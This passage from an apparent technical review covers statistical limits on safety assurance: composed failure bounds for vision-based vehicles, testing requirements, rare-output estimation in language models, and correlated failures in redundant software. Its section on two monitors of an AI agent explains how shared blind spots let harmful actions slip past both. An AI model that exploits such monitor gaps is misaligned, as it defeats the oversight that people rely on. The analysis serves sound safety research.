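The first term is the probability of failing in the first scenario. The second is the probability of surviving it and then failing in the next one, given where the aircraft ended up. Their sum is exact within the model, so it avoids the overestimate that the union bound can introduce.

If the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, its probability of reaching the error state over two bright scenarios (40 steps) is at most 3.0%. This bound rises to 32.3% if the light turns dark after the first scenario, and to 55.1% if both scenarios are dark. Pooling all the images into one table gives a bound of 30.7%, which is far too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. If the aircraft instead probably starts at the far right of the taxiway, the bound for two bright scenarios rises from 3.0% to 21.5%.

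These figures require knowing in advance when the light will change. For cases where nobody knows, Watson and colleagues prove a further rule. Let φ be a set of probability distributions over starting states. Suppose that every scenario that starts from a distribution in φ fails with probability at most ε, and that the distribution of the surviving cases is again in φ. Then k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

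1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The thousand-run example had to assume that the next run's risk stays below its limit whatever happened on earlier runs. The set φ plays a similar role here, but a solver can check within the model whether φ has the required properties. However, ε has to cover the worst scenario from the worst permitted start. The paper's example uses an ε of 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark conditions, so the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. In bright light alone, ε can be 0.01, and the bound is 9.6% after ten scenarios and 63% after a hundred.

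A second example, a simulated race car that steers by laser readings, has the same difficulty. For tracks made of left turns, right turns and straight segments in any order, the smallest ε that worked was 0.74 per segment. Leaving out left turns reduced it to 0.13, which still gives a bound of 43% for four segments. For four right turns from a good starting position, the exact calculation gives 6.9%.

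Watson and colleagues compare their method only with other calculations, not with tests of the whole system. Analysing 64 bright scenarios as one large model takes 482 seconds, whereas computing the summaries for both kinds of light takes about 80 seconds, and these can then be combined in any sequence. They point out that statistical simulation cannot give a guarantee for every possible order of scenarios, because a tester has to choose how to sample the orders.

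The results have no confidence level, because the method treats proportions from a finite set of images as the true probabilities. It also assumes that the network's errors depend only on the light and the current state. If glare on a wet patch causes errors in ten successive images, the model treats them as independent and may badly underestimate how often such runs occur. Watson and colleagues write that their probabilities "should be taken with a grain of salt", because the models of the aircraft and the car are so coarse.

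### Allowing for uncertainty in the error rates

The missing confidence level is the main thing that Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, supply. They also divide the system's states into tiles and count the perception errors in each one. But they replace each proportion with a Clopper–Pearson interval, so that the model describes a whole set of systems that fit the data. A model checker then finds the member of this set that is most likely to fail. The result is a statement inside another statement:

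P(the data yield a model for which P(success) ≥ 1 − β is true) ≥ 1 − α.

Here 1 − α is the confidence level and β bounds the probability of failure on a run.

Their first example is an agent that crosses a 12-by-12-unit square towards a waypoint. It must come within 2 units of the waypoint in fewer than 100 steps without hitting the barriers at two edges of the square. It knows its own position exactly but sees the waypoint with random error. This example has no neural network either. The researchers collected 200 position estimates in each of 576 tiles and set α at 0.05. The guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from the best of the ten starting points they checked.

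Peper and colleagues also simulated the whole system 1,000 times, and the agent succeeded every time. With 99% confidence, the probability of success is therefore at least 99.47%, and the probability of failure at most 0.53%. The composed upper bound on failure from the far corner is 31%, about sixty times as high. The composed analysis used over 115,000 position estimates, although a single estimate is much easier to collect than a complete run.

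The composed bound is so loose because the model checker assumes the least favourable error rates in each interval and the least favourable position within each tile at every step. Of the transitions that appear in the real system or the model, only about a fifth appear in both. In a separate experiment, Peper and colleagues changed only the width of the tiles. The guaranteed probability of success was 3.6% with tiles 1 unit wide, 69.5% with tiles 0.75 wide and 99.98% with tiles 0.5 wide. The main results also used tiles 0.5 wide, so some other setting must have differed. A low figure from this method may therefore reflect the model more than the system.

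The published argument also does not establish the 95% confidence level. The algorithm, as printed, divides the permitted 5% error among the possible estimates within a tile, but not among the 576 tiles. The theorem requires all the intervals to be correct at once. Ensuring this with the union bound would take a confidence level of about 99.99% for each tile, which would widen the intervals and lower the guaranteed probability of success. The true confidence may be higher than the union bound implies, because Clopper–Pearson intervals are conservative.

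The second example includes a real vision network, which estimates a toy car's position from noisy pictures. The car has to build up speed in a valley to climb a hill. Peper and colleagues report results for two starting states, and from both the guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps is 99.91%. In both states the car is already on the final slope, moving at or near its maximum speed, so the bound doesn't cover the hard part of the task, which is building up speed.

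Unlike the others, this method also checks the model against data from a new environment. The researchers start with a uniform prior over the error rates in each tile, update it with the new data, and compute the probability that the true rates lie inside the old intervals. When the environment had not changed, this probability was between 0.65 and 0.78. When they biased the waypoint estimates by 2.45 units or more, which reduced the agent's success rate to about half or less, it was zero. They left out smaller shifts because they could not say whether the old model still covered them.

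The score is a median over the tiles, so up to half of the tiles may fit worse than the score indicates, but the theorem for new environments requires the model to be valid in every tile. Peper and colleagues consider using the lowest score instead, but find it too sensitive to tiles with few data points. The median is useful for detecting large changes, but it is not a confidence level for the safety bound in the new environment.

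### Perception contracts

A different approach does without error probabilities and states a range of permitted errors. A perception contract gives, for every true state, a set of readings that the perception system may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it relative to an invariant set R, which contains only safe states and which the vehicle can always stay inside by choosing suitable actions. Let h(x, e) be the reading that perception returns in state x and environment e, and let M(x) be the set that the contract permits. The contract has to satisfy two conditions:

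- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in a stated range, h(x, e) lies in M(x).
- Correctness: if the vehicle is in a state x in R and its controller receives any reading in M(x), the next state is also in R.

For example, the contract might say that when the car is half a metre left of the lane's centre, perception reports a distance between 0.3 and 0.7 metres. The contract is correct if the controller keeps the car in its lane for every reading the contract allows. Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion. Conformance concerns the network and its surroundings, so engineers usually have to check it against data. In the terms used for the braking car, perception guarantees conformance and the controller assumes it.

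A car cannot apply the contract directly while driving, because it does not know its true state. Miao and colleagues therefore use it in reverse. Given a reading y, they find all the states that could have produced it,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}.

The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of these states, such as the one closest to the vehicle ahead. This provably keeps the car in R if perception conforms to the contract. The proof also assumes that the controller would be safe with perfect perception, and that any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

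They tested the method in a driving simulator with two widely used networks, one for detecting vehicles and one for detecting lanes. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the networks, it was unsafe in 45, including every scenario in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average to finish them. In the other 12, the car's true state had been outside the estimated set, according to the logs.

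The theorem is sound, but its main condition often fails in practice. Since no one can compute M⁻¹ exactly for these networks, Miao and colleagues trained another network to estimate it from 5,000 pairs of readings and true states. On test data, the estimated set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If each reading breaks the contract with probability 8.8%, the union bound exceeds 1 after 12 readings, which a car may take in less than a second. So the contract gives no useful bound on the failure probability of a whole drive.

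The recovery rate of 33 in 45, or 73%, cannot serve as such a bound either. The researchers chose harsh weather to make the networks fail, so the scenarios are not a random sample of driving conditions. The result still shows that cautious control can prevent many accidents with little downside.

### Chains of language-model agents

The union bound also applies to the monitoring layers of Bensalem and colleagues and the agent chains of Bhardwaj and colleagues. In both cases the proof covers only the inequality, so the reliability estimate for each layer or agent has to come from tests on tasks like those it will face in use.

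Long chains need very reliable parts. If an agent's task has 20 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, adding the failure probabilities guarantees only an 80% success rate for the whole task. Guaranteeing 99% would require 99.95% per step. Software agents often take many more than 20 steps, so this method is most useful when a task has a few large stages with a dependable check on each.

Some of the methods for cars and aircraft would be hard to transfer to agents. The methods of Watson and colleagues and of Peper and colleagues need a short list of possible states and an error table for each, but nobody can write such a list for a conversation or a software project. Vin and colleagues' method would transfer more easily, because it needs only a source of random runs and a way to decide whether each run kept the contract. Randomly selected tasks could replace the traffic scenes.

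It would be harder to check whether an agent kept the contract during a run than whether a car did. A driving simulator provides the true distance to the vehicle ahead, so testers can check a distance estimate exactly. Checking whether an agent's plan does what the user asked often requires judgement, and the person or model judging it will make mistakes. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad plans, the measured failure rate will be only slightly too low, but it could be far too low if the judge tends to accept the same kinds of mistake that the agent tends to make.

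The research agenda *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) suggests designing systems so that their safety depends less on the language model. Language models would help interpret scenes and propose plans or specifications, while conventional tools would check whatever has a precise criterion of correctness. A runtime monitor would check whether the assumptions still hold, and could hand control to a simpler controller with verified safety properties. A guarantee for such a system could rest mainly on the monitor and the simple controller, which are easier to analyse than the language model.

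But this design creates new places for errors. A perception network might convert an image into a statement such as "pedestrian ten metres ahead", which a planner then uses. Zheng and colleagues point out that a mistake in this conversion can have the right format and still invalidate all the reasoning that follows. Each conversion therefore needs its own contract and adds a term to the union bound. They also insist that when engineers combine probabilistic guarantees for components, they keep each guarantee's assumptions about input distributions. They identify combining different kinds of evidence as a research challenge.

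### How small are the bounds?

The table gives the bounds as probabilities of failure. It omits the adaptive cruise control system of Miao and colleagues because the probability that its perception component meets its contract over a whole drive was not measured, and a bound on failure can't be calculated without it.

| System | Failure bound | Confidence | Horizon | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
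| Braking car, Vin and colleagues | 5.41% | 99.8% | One simulated run | The sensor makers' guarantees hold, and the brakes are 99% reliable |
| Drone, Vin and colleagues | 0.19% | 99.9% | One simulated flight | The sensors and flight response always meet their specifications in good conditions |
| Taxiing aircraft in bright light, Watson and colleagues | 3.0% | None | 40 steps | Perception errors depend only on the light and the current state, and the aircraft probably starts centred |
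| Taxiing aircraft in any mixture of light, Watson and colleagues | 84% | None | 100 steps | The same assumption about errors, and a start within the permitted set |
| Race car on any track, Watson and colleagues | 74% | None | One segment of up to 30 steps | The car always knows which kind of segment it is on |
| Waypoint agent, Peper and colleagues | 16% to 31%, depending on the start | 95% claimed | 100 steps | The error intervals are correct in all tiles at once |
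| Hill-climbing car, Peper and colleagues | 0.09% | Not stated with this figure | 200 steps | The car starts on the final slope at high speed |

Even the best of these bounds are well above the limits that safety-critical uses require. If Dalrymple's illustrative limit of 10⁻⁴ applied to a single run, the hill-climbing car's bound would be 9 times the limit, the drone's 19 times and the braking car's about 540 times. Passenger aviation, one of the standards to which ARIA compared its aims, usually requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Even if each of the drone's simulated flights lasted an hour, its bound would be about two million times that limit.

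More testing would improve the drone's bound most. The drone had no failures in simulation, so ten times as many clean flights would make its bound about ten times smaller. The braking car's bound would improve much less because its perception failed in some tests. Even unlimited testing at the same failure rate would leave that bound at about 4.6%, including the assumed 1% for the brakes. To lower it further, engineers would have to improve the car's perception and find stronger evidence about its brakes. The waypoint agent already succeeds almost every time, so its bound could improve a great deal without any change to the agent. That would take a more precise model, such as one with smaller tiles, but Peper and colleagues already name the size of their models as the method's most obvious limitation.

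## How much testing does a useful bound need?

When a system passes every test, doubling the number of tests halves the bound on its failure rate, as it did for the drone. A bound of 1 in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, and aviation's bound of 1 in a billion per hour takes about 3 billion hours without one. Splitting the system into components usually increases the testing needed. Researchers have proposed several ways to manage with fewer tests, but each replaces the missing tests with an assumption.

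### The 3/n rule

Suppose a system breaks its specification with probability p on every run, and testers observe n independent runs. The probability that they see no violation is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np).

If a system fails each independent test with probability p, it passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which is about 5% when np = 3 and n is large. If p is larger than 3/n, the probability of passing every test is below 5%, so n tests without a failure give 3/n as an upper bound on p with 95% confidence.

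A bound of 1 in 1,000, like the one for each part of the braking car, thus takes about 3,000 clean runs. For higher confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 (99%) or 6.9 (99.9%). The drone's 3,718 clean scenes give a bound of 6.9/3,718, or 0.19%, at 99.9% confidence.

The same record supports different bounds on failure probability at different confidence levels. *Limits to Dependability Assurance* (Littlewood, 2007) gives the example of a safety system that has responded correctly 4,602 times in a row. This supports a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, below 0.5 in 1,000 with 90%, or below 0.15 in 1,000 with 50%. A small bound may therefore just reflect a low confidence level.

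Simulation can feasibly support a bound of 1 in a million per run. The drone's simulator took about 16 seconds per flight, so 3 million flights would take about 19 months on one set-up and six days on a hundred. But 3 million flights are enough only if none has a violation, and a single violation raises the requirement to about 4.7 million. A system whose true violation probability is exactly 1 in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million runs without a violation. To have a 95% chance, its violation probability would have to be almost sixty times lower than the bound.

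A bound of 1 failure in a billion hours needs 3 billion hours of testing, which is about 340,000 years, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Littlewood shows that this extreme-looking target follows from a reasonable one for the whole aircraft. If an aircraft may suffer a critical failure once in 10 million hours and has about 100 critical systems, each system's share is 1 failure in a billion hours.

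### What composition costs

Suppose that three components equally share a system target of 1 in a million and the 5% error allowance. Tests must then show that each component's violation probability is at most 1 in 3 million, with 98.3% confidence. At that confidence level the 3 in the rule becomes 4.1, so each component needs about 12.3 million clean tests, compared with 3 million for testing the whole system. Splitting the target triples the number of tests per component, and splitting the error allowance raises it by a further 37%.

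In general, each of m components needs (m/p) × ln(m/0.05) tests for a system target of p, so the total grows slightly faster than m². The table gives the numbers for a target of 1 in a million at 95% confidence. The last column uses a less demanding calculation.

| Components | Tests for each, with separate bounds | Total, with separate bounds | Total, with pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 million | 3.0 million | 3.0 million |
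| 3 | 12.3 million | 37 million | 9 million |
| 10 | 53 million | 530 million | 30 million |
| 20 | 120 million | 2.4 billion | 60 million |

The cheaper calculation is available to an engineer who sees all the test results. If three components with violation probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ each pass n tests, drawn separately for each component, the probability of this clean record is about

e^(−n(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)).

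This probability is below 5% whenever the sum of the three probabilities exceeds 3/n. So 3 million clean tests per component are enough to bound the sum, and hence the system's violation probability, at 1 in a million. The three batches of tests must be independent of each other, which testers can arrange. The components' failures in use need not be independent, because the last step is still the union bound. But the calculation requires the raw counts, so a car maker whose suppliers deliver only finished bounds needs more tests per component.

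Component tests can still be the better choice if they are quick. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that data on parts often takes less effort to collect than data on the whole, and may already exist from earlier products. With three separate bounds, component testing takes less time overall if the average component test takes less than about a twelfth as long as a full run. For the drone that would be 1.3 seconds, which might be enough to run a planner on a stored input but probably not to check a contract that covers a whole flight.

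Whether reusing bounds saves money also depends on the price of each test. After retraining the perception network, a car maker with separate bounds has to repeat only its perception tests, of which there are 12.3 million. Without composition, it has to repeat 3 million complete runs. Reuse is therefore cheaper only if a perception test costs less than about a quarter as much as a complete run.

Concentrating tests on the cases that no proof covers, as Vin and colleagues did for the braking car, reduces the number of tests the most. If a proof shows that perception can break its contract only in fog, and fog occurs on 1 run in 100, a target failure rate of 1 in a million over all runs becomes 1 in 10,000 in fog. That takes 30,000 foggy tests instead of 3 million mixed ones, but the result now also depends on the assumed frequency of fog.

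### Testing and debugging at very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli (1993), both at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the failure rates that aviation requires. Their example is a system with a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. The first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten. One failure would also be very little data for estimating a rate.

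In practice, testers repair the faults they find. Reliability growth models use the history of failures and repairs to predict how reliable the repaired program is. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, their target allows a failure probability of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the program kept improving at the same pace, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and would wait about 340,000 years for the last one to appear.

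Littlewood and Strigini explain why progress slows. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the ones that remain rarely cause failures, and removing each one helps less than removing the one before. In their data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 1/22 of the total testing time after 40 failures, but only 1/70 after 130. Repairs can also introduce new faults, and ruling this out takes another long period of testing.

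Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them fast. If a system receives one input a day in use but each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real-time systems qualify, because systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check the answers. An AI monitor that reviews one major plan a day might qualify if testers could judge its verdicts quickly and reliably. Using redundant versions of a program could also reduce the testing needed, but only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence would itself take too long.

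### What a clean record promises

Littlewood and Strigini consider a different question, which is how likely a system is to run for another t hours without failure, given that it has already run for t₀. They assume that it fails at a constant but unknown rate λ, so that it survives t hours with probability e^(−λt). Suppose an observer starts out treating all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the observer's beliefs about λ follow the density t₀e^(−λt₀), and averaging the survival probability over this density gives

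P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without failure is 50%, and the chance that it will run another million is about 1 in 1,000. To have a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure, it must already have run a billion without failure.

This agrees with the 3/n rule, since the same density gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀. But the rule gives only a weak assurance, because an observer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000 hours and still give the system a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours.

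Treating all failure rates as equally plausible is pessimistic, and Littlewood and Strigini call it unrealistic. They therefore work out what an observer must believe before testing to conclude, after only 1,000 hours without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running another million hours without one. In one example, the observer already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before any testing. They conclude that an observer who ends up this confident must have been almost as confident at the start.

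That claim is slightly too strong, because with other starting beliefs of the same mathematical form, the test raises the chance from 25% to 50%. But the point holds for any starting beliefs. A clean test of 1,000 hours rules out only the possibility that the system fails within 1,000 hours. It barely helps distinguish a system that typically lasts a million hours from one that typically lasts 100,000.

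The observer could try to justify strong initial beliefs with the developer's record. If a method has produced an extremely reliable system in all n of its past projects, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, this leaves an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini find that combining such a record with testing helps, but not enough to support the most demanding claims.

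Software may still be that reliable. Littlewood cites estimates of roughly one serious failure in 10 million hours per system for the software in cars and aircraft. But those figures come from long use by many people, and regulators need an answer before that use begins.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed their argument twenty years after submitting the original paper and found that it still held. Requirements had become stricter in some areas. For example, the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was to fail at most once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for an earlier plant. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected a common misreading of the original paper, in which they had never claimed that one numerical limit applies to all software. The limit depends on the system and the evidence available about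 it.

Fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests possible. With such tests, the main doubt is about the software that runs them and the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. More runs do not help if the oracle fails to detect the dangerous failures.

Littlewood gives an example in which good test results reduce confidence. An observer starts out 99.6% confident that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. After more than 17,000 tests without a failure, the observer's confidence falls to 66.8%. A perfect record may mean that the system is good or that the oracle that judges the tests is broken, and in this example, if the oracle is broken, the system is more likely to be bad too. Littlewood is unsure how often this happens in practice. The problem seems a particular concern for AI agents, because the oracle is often another AI model.

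### Importance sampling

Testers can use importance sampling to make failures more common in tests than in use, and then correct for the difference. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes the method. Testers draw each input x from a test distribution g instead of the operating distribution f, and give each failure the weight f(x)/g(x). The average of these weights, counting each passing run as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the failure probability in use.

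Suppose the braking car fails on 1% of runs in freezing fog and never otherwise, and freezing fog occurs on 1 run in 10,000. Its overall failure probability is then 1 in a million. If half of all simulated runs take place in freezing fog, 20,000 runs should produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate will usually be within about 10% of the truth. Ordinary sampling would need 100 million runs for the same accuracy.

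Suppose that the car also fails on 1 run in 100,000 in ordinary weather, for a reason nobody has thought of. Only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs are in ordinary weather, so there is a 90% chance that none of them reveals the fault. The estimate is then about eleven times too low, and the testers can't tell this from the data. The method is still unbiased, because the estimate is usually far too high when the runs do reveal the fault, but that doesn't help someone who runs the whole test only once. The method replaces the missing tests with the assumption that the testers' distribution covers every important way of failing.

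Wu and Hilton tried two versions on small language models. They fed the models various kinds of random text and estimated how often each model would choose a particular token (a word or part of a word) next. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find the true probabilities, which lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling was the most accurate overall.

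But for the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that testers would not know these probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, a failed search gives the same estimate of zero as a perfectly safe system would.

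### Extrapolating from near misses

A system that has never failed may still have come close, and the pattern of near misses may indicate how often it will fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to queries that might lead a language model to give dangerous information. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 1 in 1,000 will usually look harmless if the model answers it once.

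They convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores from a test set of, say, 1,000 queries. They then plot each score against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that these points should lie roughly on a straight line. They extend the line to forecast the highest p among, say, 90,000 queries.

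For misuse, forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. These large errors may matter less because many of the probabilities were tiny.

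These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they are not bounds. They were too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound can be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues left uncertainty estimates to later work. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and did not study changes in the kinds of queries people send.

The method assumes that the line stays straight beyond the last data point. This is plausible if failures are extreme versions of ordinary behaviour, as when a car brakes a little later on each worse road. It is less plausible for faults that depend on an unusual combination of inputs. For example, a car whose software crashes on one particular date may show no near misses the day before. Littlewood and Strigini observe that most software failures depend on such combinations rather than on too much of some identifiable stress.

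### Estimates from inside the network

Importance sampling works only if the search finds failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a network that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate how often the code occurs by treating the network's output as random. Wu and Hilton would like to estimate failure probabilities similarly, from the network's internal structure.

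Their main attempt uses activations, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. They record the activations for 65,536 random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. Then they combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial samples, and count how many would produce the rare token. This assumes that the two parts are independent, which uncorrelated quantities may not be. Parulekar and Liu find that the method tends to overestimate the rarest probabilities.

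Parulekar and Liu instead estimate the rare event's probability in stages. They start with a population of activations, keep those that come closest to producing the token, replace the rest with varied copies of those kept, and repeat with a stricter threshold. If they keep half the population in each of 20 rounds, the estimate is 1 in 2²⁰, or about 1 in a million. Their estimates are less biased on average but vary more from token to token, and some are far too low. The method assumes that a distribution fitted to ordinary activations also describes very unusual ones. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text.

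For a safety bound, an overestimate is better than an underestimate. But a method that tends to overestimate in one experiment may underestimate in the next, and neither method provides a confidence level. Parulekar and Liu present their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as certified bounds. The tested networks have between one and four layers, and the event is always a single token, whereas harm from an AI agent would usually involve a long series of outputs.

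It is also hard to test whether such methods work at very low probabilities, where they matter most. Researchers can check an estimator only where brute-force sampling is possible, and for a probability of 1 in a billion, even the 4.3 billion reference samples should contain only about four occurrences. Butler and Finelli raised the same problem about reliability models in 1993. They saw little reason to expect a model that is accurate at moderate failure rates to remain accurate at extremely low ones.

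### Staged deployment

A developer can also collect the missing evidence during use. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose starting on a small scale and widening use gradually, with safe operation at each stage as evidence for the next.

Without other evidence, adding operating hours in stages does not make a failure less likely. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and each stage adds 5% to the total. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, the system has about a 95% chance of getting through each stage without failure. But it takes more than 280 stages to reach a billion hours, and the chance of getting through all of them is only 1 in a million, the same as for a single jump. Stages do let the developer stop after the first failure, while few people are exposed.

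Strong evidence from before deployment can reduce the amount of testing needed. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini emphasised the difference between a low failure rate and perfection, meaning that the software has no relevant faults. If proofs and reviews justify a 90% belief in perfection, the chance of running without failure never falls below 90%, however long the system runs. Staged deployment therefore replaces the missing tests with a prior belief and the assumption that later stages resemble earlier ones. A strong belief in perfection may be reasonable for a small braking filter with a proof, but it is hard to defend for a perception network, which everyone expects to make some mistakes.

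Aviation offers some support for learning from use. Littlewood reports that the Airbus A320, which relies heavily on software, had several accidents in its early years but later had a low accident rate. Airbus attributed none of the accidents directly to software. For some aircraft types, early losses make up a disproportionate share of all accidents, so part of the evidence came from serious accidents.

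Developers could collect evidence much faster from widely used AI systems. A million copies running continuously accumulate 3 billion hours in about four months. If they fail once in 10 million hours, the first failure should appear after about ten hours. Staged deployment is therefore a powerful test for failures that are visible and limited in scale, if the system behaves the same way in later stages as in early ones. But a developer who replaces the model every few months must restart the count each time. And if a single failure could be catastrophic, the harm may already have happened by the time anyone observes one. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society may set looser requirements for a system's early years, but they want this treated as a political decision about acceptable risk, because the technical evidence cannot settle it.

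## When may failure probabilities be multiplied?

Failure probabilities may be multiplied only if the components fail independently. If they do, multiplying can give a very small bound after a modest amount of testing. About 3,000 tests without a failure support a bound of 1 in 1,000. If two components each have that bound, and the system fails only when both fail, the bound for the system is 1 in a million. Showing this directly, by testing the whole system, would take about 3 million tests without a failure.

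Dalrymple and colleagues use redundant components as an example of how to strengthen an empirical bound. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n runs, and fail independently, they fail together at most once in n² runs. Such components might be a car's laser sensor, camera and radar, which all look for the same obstacles, or several different AI models that screen inputs for malicious content. They state independence as a condition but don't say how a developer would establish it.

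### Two monitors

Suppose two monitors check every action of an AI agent, and a harmful action goes ahead only if both miss it. Each monitor misses 1 harmful action in 1,000. Let A be the event that one monitor misses a given harmful action, and B the event that the other does. Then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A),

where P(B | A) is the probability that monitor B misses an action that monitor A has already missed. If the monitors are independent, P(B | A) is still 1 in 1,000, and both miss 1 action in a million. Without any assumption, P(B | A) could be as high as 1, because the monitors might miss exactly the same actions. The bound then stays at 1 in 1,000, as if there were only one monitor.

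Most pairs probably lie in between. Suppose that 5% of each monitor's misses come from a shared cause, such as a file format that neither can read, and that the rest are independent. The shared cause contributes 0.05 × 0.001, or 5 in 100,000, and the independent misses add about 1 in a million. About 1 harmful action in 20,000 therefore gets past both monitors, which is fifty times the product of their miss rates. The true figure would stay within twice the product only if the shared cause accounted for no more than about 1 in 1,000 of each monitor's misses.

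Better monitors make this requirement stricter. If each monitor missed only 1 action in 10,000, but 5% of the misses still had a shared cause, both would miss about 5 in a million, which is 500 times the product of their miss rates. A third monitor with the same blind spot would not help much either. With three monitors that each miss 1 in 1,000, independence would imply 1 joint miss in a billion, but the shared cause alone produces 5 in 100,000.

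A developer could try to measure P(B | A) by collecting actions that monitor A missed and checking how many monitor B also misses. To show with 95% confidence that B misses at most 1 in 1,000 of them, B must catch all of about 3,000 actions that A missed. Since A misses only 1 action in 1,000, collecting them takes about 3 million harmful test actions, and multiplication was meant to avoid testing on that scale.

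A weaker claim is feasible to test. If B catches all of about 60 actions that A missed, it probably misses at most 5% of such actions. Collecting 60 misses takes about 60,000 test actions, and the same tests support an upper bound of 5 in 100,000 on how often both monitors miss an action. So a developer can realistically show that a second monitor reduces the risk by a factor of twenty, but not by a factor of a thousand.

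### Programs written separately

Independence is often a reasonable assumption for hardware. Butler and Finelli accept it for physical faults if the redundant parts have separate housings, separate power supplies, electrical isolation and good shielding. They do not accept it for software, which does not wear out. A program fails because someone made a mistake in designing or writing it, and different people may make the same mistake.

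Engineers have tried to apply redundancy to software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a voter adopts the output that most versions agree on. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently.

Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a program that decides from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which had already gone through several million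 tests.

The programs were individually reliable; six never failed, and the average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times as many as expected if failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 tests, where fewer than one such test would be expected under independence.

Dependence varied widely between pairs. Two of the Irvine programs failed on all 71 inputs on which one Virginia program failed. For one of these pairs, multiplying the two failure rates gives a joint failure rate more than 2,000 times too low. Another pair failed together 52 times, compared with the 22 expected under independence, so the product is too low by a factor of only about two. A developer could not have told from the individual failure rates which kind of pair they had.

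Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Each program had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases, which caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs that made the second one fail.

Knight and Leveson warn that their result concerns one application, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and may not extend to others. They conclude that N-version programming may be less reliable than independence implies, not that it is useless. Some supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that experiments by other researchers confirmed the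 main result.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain why programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programmers who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them whose program would fail on input x. If two of these programmers are chosen at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

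P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

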